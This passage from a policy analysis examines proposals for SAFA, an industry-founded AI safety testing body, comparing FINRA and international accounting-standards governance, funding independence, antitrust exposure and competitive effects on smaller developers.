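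That acceptance is far from certain. Zuckerberg signed the accord for Meta, which opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and he argues that each developer should be responsible for its own products. He could comply with the accord by hiring an auditor who uses Meta's criteria.

Stan reports that OpenAI has also asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. This matters for SAFA because a text American developers have already agreed on could become the starting point for international talks. Microsoft's document format took a similar path through Ecma to ISO and IEC. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards.

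In November OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, with eight other companies and six countries. The signatories promised to develop common technical standards and permit some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. SAFA's three founders therefore do not have the same international commitments, which could make it harder to write one set of rules for all of them.

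### Separating the money from the standards

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, regard FINRA as a reasonable model if its designers resolve five problems:

- Independence: developers would pay the body that assesses them, much as issuers of bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds before the 2008 financial crisis.
- National security: test results could themselves be dangerous, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a target for spies.
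- Legitimacy: the public may distrust a body that tests for what companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
- Access and talent: developers now decide, release by release, what evaluators may see, and most people who can do the work are in the private sector.
- Measurement: benchmarks become too easy, reports often omit uncertainty, and a certificate can become outdated when the system changes.

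Their first recommendation is to split the work into safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation, each with its own organisation and budget. No money from an AI company would pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would instead pay for testing tools that all evaluators could use, perhaps through MLCommons.

This would remove the most obvious form of pressure, since a developer could not cut the budget of the people setting its pass mark. But unless the rules also covered membership, a developer could still send an engineer to help write the specification, and a body with a small budget would be tempted to accept the free help.

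Default settings in the shared tools could also determine matters that belong in the specification. For example, the specification might ask for "an appropriate number of attempts", while the testing software, which developers paid for, runs each question once unless the tester changes a setting. Most testers will probably leave the setting alone. For the separation to work in practice, the independent group that writes the specification would need to approve such defaults.

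### A board modelled on accounting

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) rejects supervision by a federal agency. Gadinis argues that since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so the president would control an AI regulator too. This is also an objection to copying FINRA, because FINRA's most important safeguards depend on the SEC.

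He thinks developers already have much of what they need. The large ones publish safety frameworks, report on their models' limits and let some outsiders test the models before release. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. Developers still lack a written standard from an independent body and auditors who check that each company has followed it.

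Gadinis's example is international accounting. In 1973 the profession's organisations founded a committee in London to write standards, and for about 25 years it remained what he calls a club. It changed because the SEC would not otherwise recognise its rules. Since 2001 its members have left their firms to work full-time on salaries paid by a foundation. In 2009 securities regulators formed a monitoring board that approves the foundation's trustees, who appoint the people who write the standards. The board has no say over the standards themselves. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the use of these standards.

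If SAFA adopted this design, its founders could fund it without choosing or employing the people who write its standards. The regulators could block an unsuitable trustee but could not change a limit on harmful answers.

The accounting committee reformed under pressure from an agency whose approval it wanted. SAFA's founders face no comparable pressure in the United States, where the government asked them to agree among themselves. The European Commission might be able to apply some, for example by giving little weight to test reports that follow rules the developers wrote alone. Large customers could do the same.

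The two proposals also conflict over funding. Gadinis's model could use a compulsory fee on developers, like the one that helps to fund FASB, the US accounting board. The rule that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose would treat that fee as industry money, so it could not pay for specifications. Government funding would satisfy their rule but would give the White House a way to punish a board it disliked. Foundations could help, provided their wealth did not come from shares in a developer. A compulsory fee would need a law, but it is probably the more reliable source because no company could stop paying after a bad result.

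### Would SAFA protect its founders from competition?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails. According to The Straits Times, he objects to who writes the standards, who else may take part and which companies benefit. Cohere later signed the Paris call's pledge on common standards alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which supports his claim that he does not oppose standards themselves. As a competitor, he would have a commercial reason to object even to a fair scheme.

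The cost of testing is one way a well-meant standard could favour large firms. If an independent test costs $2 million per model, one test takes 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 4% for a developer with revenue of $50 million. Many open-source developers give their models away and have no sales to pay for a test. But nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights have been published, which is a good reason to test a dangerous open model at least as carefully as a closed one.

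The founders plan to leave most open-source models out of the first round, which partly answers this objection by sparing smaller developers the cost. But those developers would still have no say in a standard that may apply to them later. Reserved seats like FINRA's and fees that rise with a company's revenue would help.

Antitrust law poses a risk to the founders. Amodei has acknowledged that an agreement between developers to slow down could effectively breach it, and has asked the government for a narrow waiver. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google already face a lawsuit accusing them of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord's clause on regular meetings might work as a waiver. That seems optimistic because, although a president can influence which cases federal agencies bring, a voluntary accord does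 not stop a competitor or customer from suing, as Hydrolevel sued ASME over its boiler code.

Under antitrust law, a common test is easier for AI developers to defend than an agreement on the pace of development, because the test leaves each company free to compete on what it releases and when. The antitrust risk grows if the test excludes a rival without good technical reasons. FINRA faces less of this risk because courts have generally accepted that rules under close SEC supervision are exempt from antitrust law.

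Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, a standards body that notifies the antitrust agencies of its work pays only actual damages if it loses an antitrust case, instead of three times that amount. With this limit, the first award against ASME would have been $2.5 million instead of $7.5 million. To qualify, a body must be open, balance interests, follow due process, hear appeals and decide by consensus. SAFA would therefore have a financial reason to admit outsiders and hear appeals, but its founders would remain exposed because the act does not protect companies that take part.

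### Rules without a regulator

David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called self-policing "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). A participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work told The Information that founding such organisations may not solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating institutions. Both know the companies' safety work first-hand. Stan's report that SAFA's enforcement powers remain undefined gives their doubts some support.

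Competition would make voluntary rules hard to keep. A 30-day review takes up more than half the time that the leading model typically stays ahead. A developer outside SAFA could release its model immediately and take customers from members who were still waiting for results. Members would then have a reason to shorten the review or weaken the test, even if none of them wanted to at the start.

In the founders' defense, The Information reports that they first wanted a body with federal oversight and changed course when the executive order failed. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has called on the government to set up formal safety standards and a regulator. Hassabis always intended the voluntary stage to be temporary. A voluntary body could also begin work within months, while Congress might take years to pass a law.

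If testing becomes compulsory, legislators will probably start from the rules SAFA has written by then. The accord suggests that its steps might one day become law, and Gadinis argues that the EU's AI Act copied the companies' existing arrangements almost intact. By then, the founders could have decided how to define a frontier model, how many attempts to allow per question and what qualifications auditors need, before any public body had to approve those decisions. A public majority on the board would therefore be most useful from the first day, though the founders would have no legal obligation to accept one at that point.
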